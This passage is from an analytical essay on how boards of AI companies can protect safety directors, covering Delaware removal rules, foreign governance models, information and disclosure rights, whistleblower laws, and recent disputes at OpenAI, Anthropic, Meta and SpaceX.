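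The public record of these three decisions therefore contains no case in which a trust-elected director opposed management and the trust had to decide whether to keep them. It provides no evidence that Anthropic punishes dissent or that the trust would protect it. The trustees can record disagreement in their commentary at the end of the *Public Benefit Report*, which Anthropic (2026) plans to publish every year.

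The trustees' choice for the vacant seat may be more revealing, because they make it themselves. A safety researcher who had publicly disagreed with Anthropic would have the knowledge to challenge a launch and some record of dissent. Another experienced chief executive would restore the trust's majority, but that person's vote would be harder to predict if a launch was three weeks away and the tests were unfinished.

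## Rules that make a director hard to remove

Anthropic's trust can protect a director only because Delaware law makes an exception for directors elected by a special class of shares. The ordinary rule, in section 141(k) of the state's company law (reproduced in Justia's *2024 Delaware Code*, 2024), lets the holders of a majority of the shares remove any director at any time, with or without cause. Cause means something like serious misconduct. Because shareholders don't need it, they could remove Weller for preventing a launch.

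### Delaware's default rule and its exceptions

Weller's fellow directors do not have this power. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* describes *Kurtz v. Holbrook*, a 2010 case in which a judge struck down a bylaw that would have shrunk a board, because abolishing an occupied seat would also remove the director in it. At a nonprofit, the same rules apply to the organisation's members, so OpenAI's directors, who were its only members, could originally remove each other.

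A Delaware company cannot make its directors harder to remove just by writing a stricter rule into its charter or bylaws. *Doubling Down on Plain Language* (2017) explains that VAALCO Energy's charter allowed removal only for cause even though its board was not staggered, and a judge held the provision invalid. The same court later rejected a bylaw that required two-thirds of the votes to remove a director, according to National Law Review's *Chancery Court Invalidates Supermajority Director Removal Bylaw*. A company that wants to protect its safety directors therefore has to use one of the statute's exceptions.

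Staggered boards, which elect only one class of directors a year, are an exception. Unless the charter provides otherwise, shareholders can remove these directors only for cause. The law firm Richards, Layton & Finger (2020) notes that courts set the threshold for cause so high that a hostile bidder could not realistically win control by removing directors for cause. Shareholders probably could not remove a director over one delayed launch either.

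Research on staggered boards mostly concerns takeovers and share prices, so it offers little evidence on whether their members object more often. Staggering also protects every director, including those who never question management, and shareholders need two annual elections to replace a majority. But if the board and the shareholders agree, they can end the staggering and then remove the director they dislike. The plaintiff in *Roven v. Cotter* (1988) argued that such a plan was illegal. The VAALCO ruling makes that argument hard to sustain, because the for-cause rule ends when the staggering does.

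Another exception applies to companies with cumulative voting, which lets shareholders put all their votes on one candidate. With *n* seats up for election, a group holding more than 1/(*n* + 1) of the votes can be sure of electing one director. On a board of nine, that is just over 10%. The statute lets a group of that size block the removal of a single director without cause. If the company staggers its board and elects three directors a year, the group needs more than 25%, so staggering weakens this protection. Cumulative voting also lets a small group of investors keep a bad director on the board.

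The exception for directors elected by a special class of shares, which protects the trust's directors at Anthropic, covers only removal without cause. The shareholders as a whole can apparently still remove such directors for cause.

### How long the protection lasts

Protection against removal helps Weller only until her term ends. If a dispute is equally likely to arise at any point, she will have half her term left on average, or six months with annual elections and 18 months on a staggered board. At a company that launches a major model every four months, she could oppose one or two more launches with annual elections and four or five on a staggered board. When her term ends, the nominating committee can choose somebody else. Delaware directors stay in office until a successor is elected, so the company has to fill her seat with another person to get her off the board.

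A single fixed term removes the hope of renomination. The best evidence for this rule is that Chinese directors dissented somewhat more in their final term. But those directors had already been reappointed once, so the finding does not show how directors would behave if they knew from the start that they would serve only one term.

Delaware law would allow a long single term for a safety director, because a charter can set any term for directors elected by a special class. A six-year term would cover many launches. Management could still influence her by hinting at a consulting contract afterwards, though a ban on later employment would prevent this. Colleagues could also delay a disputed decision until she left. And the company would lose even a good director at the end of her term, when she knew the most about its models.

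### Letting someone else choose the director

A 2005 Italian law reserves at least one board seat for investors other than the controlling shareholder, through a system called list voting. Shareholders who own enough of the company, generally 1% to 2%, can each propose a list of candidates. Most directors come from the list with the most votes, but at least one comes from the runner-up. In an example from Marchetti and colleagues, the controlling shareholder's list wins 53% of the votes and the institutional investors' list wins 20%, so the investors get at least one of nine seats. A runner-up list with ties to the controlling shareholder does not count, so the controlling shareholder cannot use a second list to take the reserved seat.

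Some evidence suggests that these directors behave differently. Minority investors had appointed 42.5% of the independent directors who openly voted no, abstained or resigned in protest, compared with 5.4% of those who abstained or left quietly. However, the samples are small (54 and 73 cases), and the quiet cases came from smaller companies with more concentrated ownership, where minority investors may have had no seat. The study also leaves out directors who stayed and voted yes, so it cannot show how often minority directors dissent.

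The Italian data also suggest that a company should appoint more than one safety director. Until about 2010, most independent directors who dissented did so alone. Solitary dissent then became less common, and there was none in 2014. Marchetti and colleagues think that independent and minority directors may have encouraged each other as their numbers grew. By 2015, institutional investors' candidates held an average of 2.3 seats on the boards of large companies where they had any.

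List voting helps a director win a seat but does much less to protect it. Marchetti and colleagues point out that a controlling shareholder can easily remove dissenters. Some companies' bylaws also end every director's term if any director resigns. The controlling shareholder's allies could resign to force a new election, though minority investors could then re-elect the dissenter. Weller could also use such a clause by threatening to resign, because her resignation would put all her colleagues' seats at risk.

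For AI safety, the larger problem is that minority shareholders are still investors, who would lose money if their director delayed a profitable model.

Israel gives stronger protection during the term. Its Companies Law requires most public companies to have at least two external directors with no ties to the controlling shareholder. Electing one normally takes a majority of the votes cast by disinterested, non-controlling shareholders, unless very few of them object. The term is three years and can generally be renewed twice. Shareholders can dismiss an external director only by the same special majority, and only if she has stopped meeting the legal qualifications or broken her duty of loyalty. A court can remove her on similar grounds.

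The Israeli law also limits some of the ways a company could get around a director it cannot easily remove. Every committee that exercises the board's powers must include an external director, and the company cannot employ an external director for two years after she leaves the board. But the board usually proposes the candidates, so the other shareholders may be able to reject a loyalist but not choose a critic. A director who wants another term must also win an election. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach's study of board minutes does not test these rules, because ministers appointed the directors in its sample.

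Neither country gives the choice to anyone responsible for public safety. A trust, foundation or government agency could make it instead, but no public case has tested whether such a body would protect a director in a dispute. Shareholders would also have no easy way to correct a bad choice.

### Two protected directors on a board of nine

Suppose Weller's company expands its board to nine and adds a second safety director, Okafor. A trust elects both safety directors for three-year terms and has promised not to remove them without cause. The other seven directors want to launch models with less interference. The table shows what those seven could try.

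| What the seven do | Result for Weller and Okafor | Rule that would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Outvote them 7–2 | They object, but the launch goes ahead | Launches need eight votes out of nine |
| Add six seats | They need six allies for a majority instead of three | The charter fixes the size of the board |
| Give launch decisions to a committee of three other directors | They lose their vote on launches | Both sit on any committee that decides launches |
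| Form a subcommittee of the safety committee without them | They lose their say on safety | The safety committee cannot delegate its powers |
| Let management approve launches | They learn about launches afterwards | The charter reserves launches for the board |
| Cut their fees | Their work on the board costs them income | Fees stay fixed for the whole term |
| Persuade the trust to choose other people next time | They leave when their terms end | Single terms |

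By default, Delaware law lets a committee create a subcommittee of its own members and give it all the committee's powers. If the safety committee consists of Weller, Okafor and three other directors, those three could use their majority to form a subcommittee of themselves and make every safety decision without the two directors the trust chose for that work.

A protected seat makes dissent more attractive. At the Chinese rates, opposing a launch in a secret vote was worth −9 points to Weller, because she had a 15% chance of losing her seat if she lost the vote. If her seat is completely safe, the value rises to 0.08 × 60, or +4.8, and she objects. But she still loses the vote 92% of the time, and to improve those odds the company would have to change how the board makes decisions.

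One way is to give the safety directors extra votes, which Delaware allows if the charter provides for it. With three votes each, Weller and Okafor would have six of the board's 13 votes and would need only one other director for a majority. With four each, they would have eight of 15 and could decide everything on their own, including who runs the company, which is far more power than they need to stop a dangerous launch.

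Requiring eight of nine votes only for launches is a better solution. The two safety directors could then delay a launch together, but neither could do so alone, which gives some protection against one stubborn or mistaken director.

These rules should be in the charter, because boards can often change bylaws without a shareholder vote. The seven could still recommend a charter amendment and the shareholders could approve it, so the trust would also need a veto over changes to its directors' powers.

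### Companies with a controlling shareholder

Mark Zuckerberg holds roughly 13% of Meta's stock but 61% of the votes, according to the shareholder proposal in PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. He can therefore decide who sits on the board, and Meta acknowledges this risk in its annual report (ICCR, 2026).

American regulators once tried to protect some of Meta's directors from Mark Zuckerberg. In 2019 Facebook, now Meta, settled a privacy case with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for $5 billion and agreed to set up a privacy committee of outside directors. JD Supra reports that the company could remove them only for cause and with the votes of two-thirds of its shares. The FTC's announcement referred instead to a supermajority of the board. If JD Supra is right, Zuckerberg's current 61% of the votes would leave him 5.7 percentage points short of two-thirds,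 and he would need about 15% of the votes that other people hold to remove a committee member.

Zuckerberg could more easily wait for a troublesome committee member's term to end than remove them. Meta's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026), which it sent to shareholders before their annual meeting, shows that all its directors serve one-year terms, so he could vote for somebody else at the next meeting. Requiring a two-thirds vote for removal gives a director little protection if a simple majority can decline to renew them a few months later.

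Meta's board can also change its own structure, and a less friendly board could use that power against a safety director. In June 2025 the board disbanded its privacy and product compliance committee and created an audit and privacy committee, which oversees compliance for generative AI among many other things. In 2026 it reduced its size from 14 seats to 12 when two directors retired. There is no sign that either change was meant to punish anyone, and the new committee's members still have to meet the FTC's independence requirements.

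At Meta, other directors could help Weller be heard. Eleven of the 12 directors nominated in 2026 were independent under Nasdaq's rules, and the lead independent director can call special meetings and put items on the agenda. But Zuckerberg is both chair and chief executive, and in the Italian data only 11% of open dissents came from boards where one person held both jobs, compared with 29% of the quiet cases. Her re-election would still depend on him.

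At Alphabet, Google's parent company, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held slightly more than half of the votes in 2025, but neither had a majority alone. If one founder supported Weller, the other would need the votes of many outside shareholders to remove her. She would therefore be somewhat more secure than at Meta, but only while the founders disagreed.

A dissenting director would have the least security at SpaceX, which acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026. Fortune (2026) put Elon Musk's share of the votes after the company's stock market listing at about 82.4%. SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, an amended prospectus, gives 84.4% because it includes his options. Wang reported for Reuters that the board would have nine members. Musk's Class B shares let him elect 51% of them, rounded up to five. All the shareholders together elect the other four, and his majority of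 the votes lets him choose those as well.

SpaceX's charter lets a majority of the relevant votes remove any of the other eight directors with or without cause. Shareholders can also act in writing, without a meeting or advance notice, so Weller could be removed the same day she voted against a Grok release. Cumulative voting would not protect her even if the charter allowed it, because outside shareholders have about 16% to 18% of the votes and would need more than 20% to be sure of electing one of the four directors. CII (2026), an association of pension funds and other large investors, complained that buyers of the ordinary shares would have "little or no voice" in running the company.

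Only SpaceX's Class B shareholders can remove Musk from the board or as chief executive, so the other eight directors could not dismiss him even if they all agreed. Anthropic's trust uses a similar legal device, but to protect directors from investors and management.

SpaceX also announced in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it would use the exemptions from Nasdaq's governance rules for controlled companies. Weller could still rely on the rule that a listed company must disclose a director's resignation over a disagreement, but apart from that, she would keep her seat only as long as Musk wanted her there.

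A higher voting threshold helps against an owner with this much power only if it exceeds the owner's share of the votes. Israel's approach is more reliable because it gives the other shareholders a separate vote. If SpaceX adopted it for two safety directors, Musk could not install or remove them without the support of other investors. Those investors might want the launch as much as he did, so it would be better to give this power to a body with no stake in the company. But a controlling shareholder would probably have to agree to either arrangement, unless a law or a regulator required it.

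### When the protected director is the problem

A director who is hard to remove may be wrong, lazy or too close to management. These faults need different remedies, and a general power of removal is a poor remedy for being wrong. If Weller's colleagues could remove her whenever they thought she was wrong about a launch, she would have no protection when she disagreed with them. The board can usually outvote her instead. A mistaken director does serious harm only if she can block decisions alone, which is a good reason to require two objections to block one.

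Laziness is easier to define. Meta reports whether its directors attended at least 75% of their meetings, and a company could make falling below a similar threshold a stated cause for removal. It could also list taking secret payments or refusing to read test reports. The list should be short and state that voting no or criticising the company is not a cause for removal.

Even a short list can be abused. Management could accuse Weller of leaking confidential information after she gave an interview, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the accusation was true. The people she opposed should therefore not decide whether she did. A judge would be more neutral and would have to give reasons. Delaware law already lets a court remove a director, but essentially only after a conviction connected with her duties or a judgment that she was disloyal. A court case can also take months and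 would do little about a director who attends meetings but never prepares.

A director who is too close to management is the hardest case, because she may attend every meeting, break no rule and always vote yes. Secure tenure protects her as well as it does Weller. The body that appointed her could replace her if it can see how she voted and is itself independent of management. If it can't or won't replace her, waiting for a fixed term to end is probably the only practical remedy, so terms of three to six years seem safer than indefinite ones.

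A more modest compromise is to delay removals. If a vote to remove a director took effect only after 90 days, Weller would still be on the board when it decided on a launch three weeks away. Shareholders would keep the final say over who sits on the board, but they could not remove a director to get one particular model launched. In Delaware, an ordinary company probably could not put this delay in its bylaws, because the courts read section 141(k) strictly. The largest shareholders would have to promise it in a contract.

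## Rules that let a director learn the facts and speak

A promise to keep Weller on the board for another 90 days would not give her the right to see what the company's testers had found or to repeat it in public. She happens to know that the tests are unfinished, but a director who hears about testing only from the executives who want to launch may never learn that there is anything to object to.

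### The right to see the company's records

Section 220(d) of Delaware's company law lets any director examine the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to her position. The company has to prove that a director's purpose is improper, whereas a shareholder who asks for records has to show a proper purpose. If the company refuses, the director can ask the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, to order the inspection. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the court called a director's right to information "essentially unfettered" and held that it normally extends to the legal advice the company receives.

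The same ruling describes how a board can keep legal advice from one of its members. The directors can agree to the restriction in advance, or the board can openly form a committee without that director and let it hire its own lawyers. A director also loses access once the dispute is so hostile that she can't reasonably regard the company's lawyers as hers. If Weller threatens to sue over the launch, the company can probably stop showing her what its lawyers write about it.

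Test results are not normally legal advice, so Weller should still be able to see them. A determined management could have its lawyers commission the tests and then claim that the results are privileged. A judge might reject that claim, but probably not within three weeks, because even the fast procedure for inspection cases usually takes longer. Her right to inspect is therefore mostly useful as a threat. A rule that directors receive any test report within two days of asking would help her more.

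The right is also limited to directors, so Christiano has it at the OpenAI Foundation but not at the operating company, and Anthropic's trustees do not have it.

### Staff and lawyers who work for the committee

The audit committee of a listed American company already has its own sources of information. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after Enron collapsed, the committee can hire lawyers and other advisers at the company's expense. It must also give employees a confidential, anonymous way to complain about the accounts. An AI company could write similar rules into its safety committee's charter.

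A few technical staff could do work that a part-time director can't, such as reading the raw results and noticing when a report omits a test that appeared in the last one. They would also need some protection from management. Professional standards for internal auditors call for the board to approve the appointment and removal of the chief auditor. If a safety committee had the same power over the head of testing, management would find it harder to hide information from the committee.

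Independent lawyers would have been useful in 2023, when an OpenAI lawyer told the directors that they had to resign at once. But a director who hires a lawyer during a dispute appears to be preparing for a fight, and under *Kalisman* she may lose access to the company's own legal advice as a result. A law firm that advises the outside directors every year would attract less suspicion.

Delaware law gives boards a reason to set up regular safety reports. In 2015, listeria in Blue Bell Creameries ice cream killed three people. A shareholder sued, alleging that managers had known of contamination for years while the board had no committee or regular discussion on food safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead because directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor the risks most central to the business. Weller can cite the ruling when she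 asks for reports, though a fairly weak reporting system would probably satisfy it.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Staff and outside evaluators often know about a problem before any director does. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had asked to examine the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes Wang as a programme manager.

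OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific violations or link them to METR. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

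The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the SSC and two other oversight bodies. They wrote that Korbak had tried to follow policies that were still changing during an unprecedented investigation. Balesni had been talking with people at other companies about limits on models whose reasoning is hard to monitor. He said board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

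Wang's case concerned an executive's email. The researchers say that OpenAI gave her access to it for recruiting and failed to remove that access when she asked, and that she later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. The company has not confirmed this.

OpenAI also reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the research group Redwood Research. This detail comes from *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), which describes a letter that twenty House Democrats sent to Altman on 29 October. Disappearing messages would make it hard for OpenAI to check what its staff had shared, which is a reasonable concern for an employer.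 They are not evidence that anyone shared a secret, and the researchers deny doing so.

The evidence is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI punished careless handling of information or used that as a pretext. The SSC is better placed to find out because it could read the messages and policies in confidence. It has not publicly said whether it did, or whether it knew about the firings beforehand.

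The most worrying detail for a board is a rumour about a shared "board-level memo". Korbak and colleagues wrote that people were making allegations about the memo, which nobody had raised with them. It is unclear what the memo contained or whether it played any part in the firings. But if employees believe it did, they may stop sending papers to directors.

An earlier case may have taught them the same thing. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had fired, said its human resources department had officially warned him for sharing a security memo with the board. *OpenAI #8*, a post on the blog thezvi, collects his statements and notes that the main official reason for firing him was a different document, which he had shared with outside researchers. OpenAI told *The New York Times* that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

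### How a board hears from frightened staff

Fear of dismissal matters more when few people know about a problem. Suppose five testers know that the company skipped a safety check, and each has a 30% chance of telling a director. The chance that the board finds out is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83.

If a round of firings cuts each tester's willingness to speak from 30% to 15%, the chance that the board hears anything falls to about 56%. If only one tester knows, it falls from 30% to 15%. These figures are invented and assume that the testers decide independently. In practice they talk to each other, and if they all become afraid together, the board's chance of hearing anything is lower.

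Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly in tests, according to the House letter that Constantin describes. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The employees apparently warned only management. A direct line to the SSC would have brought the warning to people with less reason to protect the schedule.

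A hotline may not be enough to protect people who report concerns. In June 2024, a group of OpenAI staff wanted more protection for whistleblowers, even though the company already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, Boeing's shareholders sued its directors, and a 2021 settlement required the company to appoint a director with safety expertise and set up an ombudsman programme. In 2024, an expert panel convened by the US aviation regulator still doubted that Boeing's reporting channels protected employees from retaliation.

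Directors could rely less on employees volunteering information if they questioned testers routinely. If Weller interviews five people before every launch, being interviewed doesn't mark anyone as an informer. The committee could also interview everyone who leaves the safety staff, and require management to get its consent before firing any safety employee. An employee who deserved to be fired could use the consent rule to delay the dismissal, but a review lasting a few days, with the employee suspended on full pay, would limit the delay.

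Outside evaluators can report to the SSC as well as to management. OpenAI's chief executive promised on 12 September 2026 to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, and Korbak and colleagues feared the company would use the firings to narrow that access. An evaluator still depends on whoever hires it, so management would have fewer ways to soften an unwelcome finding if the SSC chose METR, paid it and received its drafts.

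Members of Congress can also send the company questions. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI why it had deployed Astra after acknowledging that the model would be harder to monitor. It also asked about the SSC. Such letters help a director only if she sees management's answers before they go out. According to the House letter, OpenAI's reply to an earlier set of questions left out the two employees' warnings.

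### What a director may say in public

Directors owe the company confidentiality as part of their duty of loyalty. Weller can say that AI companies should finish testing models before releasing them, and she can rely on any published fact, but she can't reveal that her own company's tests are unfinished. Announcing how she voted is also risky, since a board's deliberations are normally confidential. These limits apply even if she speaks as a private citizen, as Christiano did.

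A director does not have to help mislead anyone. Delaware's Supreme Court held in *Malone v. Brincat* (1998) that directors who knowingly give shareholders false information breach their duties, even when they are not asking for a vote. If management wants every director to sign a statement that testing is complete, she can refuse, and her missing signature may prompt useful questions.

Companies sometimes go to great lengths to find the source of a leak. In 2006 investigators working for Hewlett-Packard posed as directors and journalists to obtain their phone records, and identified the director George Keyworth as a source. Another director, Tom Perkins, resigned in protest at the methods. The company left his reason out of its public filing, and the SEC later found that this omission broke its rules. The chair, Patricia Dunn, also lost her position over the episode, so a leak investigation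 can harm the people behind it too.

A board can agree in writing, before any dispute, on what its members may say publicly. It could let any director say that she opposed a launch and briefly explain why, if she leaves out technical details that might help an attacker. Management would lose the appearance of a unanimous board. But without such an agreement, a director who wants to speak has to guess how much she can say before someone accuses her of disloyalty.

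### Votes and reasons that reach the public

Unlike South Dakota and Vermont, Delaware has no general rule treating a silent director as having agreed with the majority, but recording a dissent there still has practical value. Since its amendment in 2025, section 220 has expressly allowed a shareholder with a proper purpose to inspect board minutes and the papers behind board decisions. If Weller has her reasons written into the minutes, they may come out in a lawsuit years later, which gives her colleagues some incentive to answer them.

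In Britain, the FRC code states that directors' unresolved concerns should be recorded in the minutes. Under the Companies Act 2006, if shareholders propose to remove a director, she can require the company to send them a written statement of reasonable length, and she can speak at the meeting. A court can stop her if she abuses this right, which American directors generally lack. It would let Weller lawfully put her side to the shareholders voting on her removal, but it wouldn't apply if the company declined to nominate her again.

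India requires more disclosure than the United States when an independent director resigns. Within seven days, a listed company must publish her resignation letter and detailed reasons, along with her confirmation that there were no other material reasons. The American Form 8-K rule requires an explanation only if there was a disagreement. An Indian director can still hide a dispute by citing "personal reasons", but she has to sign a false statement to do so.

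China's 2023 reform tightened its rules on disclosing dissenting votes. An independent director who votes no or abstains must now explain her grounds and the risks she sees, and the company must publish her opinion with the board's decision. The new rules also require the board to grant a postponement if two or more independent directors request one in writing because they consider the papers for a meeting incomplete, unconvincing or late.

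This rule would suit Weller's dispute well, because she and one colleague could postpone the vote over the missing test results without having to prove that the model is dangerous. It would work only if the charter reserved launch decisions for the board. Two obstinate directors could also delay a vote repeatedly by finding new gaps in the papers, but a limit of one or two postponements would prevent that.

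Publishing every vote may push disagreement out of the formal meeting, as seems to have happened in Taiwan. It might also reveal a weakness in a model before the company has fixed it. A safety committee could avoid the second problem by waiting six months to publish its votes and reasons, although by then the launch would be over.

### Legal costs and insurance

A director on a university salary can't afford to fight a company in court for long. Delaware law allows a company to pay a director's legal costs as a case proceeds, if she promises to repay them if it turns out she wasn't entitled to them. If she defends herself successfully, the company must reimburse her. It can also cover damages and settlements in cases that outsiders bring, if she acted in good faith. When the company itself sues her, it can normally cover only her legal costs.

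The terms for advance payment of legal fees matter most to someone who has fallen out with the board. In *Schoon v. Troy Corp.* (2008), a judge upheld a company's decision to remove former directors from its bylaw on these payments before it made claims against one of them. The legislature changed the law in 2009, so a company now can't withdraw such a right after the events in dispute unless the original provision allowed it to. Weller should still ask for a signed contract before she joins, because companies generally don't have to offer advance payments at all.

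Insurance has gaps as well. Many policies exclude claims that a company brings against its own directors, so Weller might not be covered if management sued her over an alleged leak. Charters often exempt directors from damages for carelessness, but the law does not let them do so for disloyalty, which would probably include a deliberate leak. The usual arrangements also cover only the cost of defending a case, so she might have to pay to sue for records herself. A company could close these gaps fairly cheaply by promising to pay for one inspection lawsuit and buying a separate policy for its outside directors.

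### Whistleblower laws and the boardroom

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" at companies that develop the most advanced models. An outside director is not normally an employee, so the law does not appear to protect Weller. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have defined employees to include contractors, unpaid advisers and corporate officers, but it did not mention outside directors.

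The law may still help a director hear from employees. A company cannot punish a covered employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a person with authority over the employee. This protection does not cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter.

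If a launch is three weeks away, a quarterly report has only about a 23% chance (3 in 13) of arriving in time. Christiano may not be entitled to one at all, because he is only an observer at the operating company. A company could easily fix both problems, because nothing prevents it from sending each report to its safety committee the day it arrives.

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive goes further. Article 4 covers members of a company's administrative, management or supervisory body, "including non-executive members". The directive protects directors from retaliation if they report a breach of the EU laws within its scope, and the company has to prove that any later harm to them had another cause. They can go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if they have reasonable grounds to see an imminent or manifest danger to the public. The EU's AI Act applies the directive to breaches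 of the act itself.

The directive would not help a director who merely thinks a lawful launch is unwise. It is also unclear how far it protects a director in California who sits on the board of a Delaware company with a European subsidiary. It is most useful to directors of AI companies based in Europe. But it shows that lawmakers can protect directors as well as employees, which California could do by adding a few words to its definition.

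### How many allies a director needs

Solomon Asch's experiments, summarised in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), measured how hard it is to disagree alone. A student had to say which of three lines matched a fourth after several actors had given the same wrong answer. Students went along with the actors on 36.8% of these trials, although people working alone almost never made a mistake. When one actor gave the right answer, the students' errors fell by about three-quarters.

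The students' errors also dropped sharply when one actor chose a line that was even more wrong than the majority's. If the same holds in a boardroom, a colleague who opposes the launch because of its price could make it easier for Weller to oppose it on safety grounds. But when an ally joined the majority partway through, the students' errors rose to nearly their old level.

Directors have expertise and something to lose, and a launch decision is much less clear than the length of a line. But the basic result has held up. Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the experiment in Switzerland and found errors on 33% of trials, or 25% when they paid for correct answers. People also conformed when asked for political opinions.

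A consistent minority can also influence the majority. In an experiment by Serge Moscovici and colleagues (1969), two actors in a group of six called blue slides green. When they did so every time, the other four also said green in 8.4% of their answers, compared with 1.25% when the actors were inconsistent and 0.25% in groups without actors. Even a consistent minority therefore changed few answers, at least when everyone could see that it was wrong.

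The evidence from real boards mostly concerns women on male-dominated boards. Konrad, Kramer and Erkut (2008) interviewed 50 women directors of large American companies, along with some chief executives and company secretaries. They concluded that colleagues often treated a lone woman as a token, that two women had more influence, and that having women on the board seemed normal once there were three. These findings rest on people's recollections, which are weak evidence of what a board would have done with a different number of women.

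The minutes of the Israeli state-owned companies provide better evidence. In *Gender and Board Activeness* (2017), Miriam Schwartz-Ziv counted actions such as asking for more information, and reports that boards were about 79% more active when at least three men and three women attended. Men and women both became more active. Companies that appoint three women may differ in other ways, and women directors do not necessarily share a minority opinion the way safety directors might. No comparable study has counted safety directors.

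Given these findings, a second safety director is the most valuable addition because the first is then no longer isolated. A third probably helps the board discuss safety as ordinary business.

The table ranks the protections by how strong the evidence is that they help a dissenting director. The ratings are judgements, and none of the evidence comes from a controlled comparison of AI companies.

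| Protection | Evidence | Cost | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or three safety directors | Moderate: experiments and board minutes | Board seats | Five-member SSC, two of them outside the PBC's board | Two on the safety and risk committee |
| Published votes and reasons | Moderate: reactions to dissent in China | Lower share price, less open discussion | No | No |
| Staff reports that reach directors | Limited: individual cases | Low | Yes, SB 53 requires them quarterly | Yes, SB 53 requires them quarterly |
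| Committee's own staff and lawyers | Limited: individual cases | Salaries and fees | Right to resources, but no public sign of staff | No public sign of staff |
| Right to inspect records | Clear in law, untested in safety disputes | Low, unless it leads to court | Yes, but not for observers | Yes for directors, by agreement for trustees |
| Postponement if papers are incomplete | Untested in safety disputes | Short delays | No known rule | No known rule |
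| Legal costs and insurance | Untested as an aid to dissent | Premiums and legal fees | Likely, terms unclear | Likely, terms unclear |
| Whistleblower cover for directors | Untested | Low | Not under SB 53 | Not under SB 53 |
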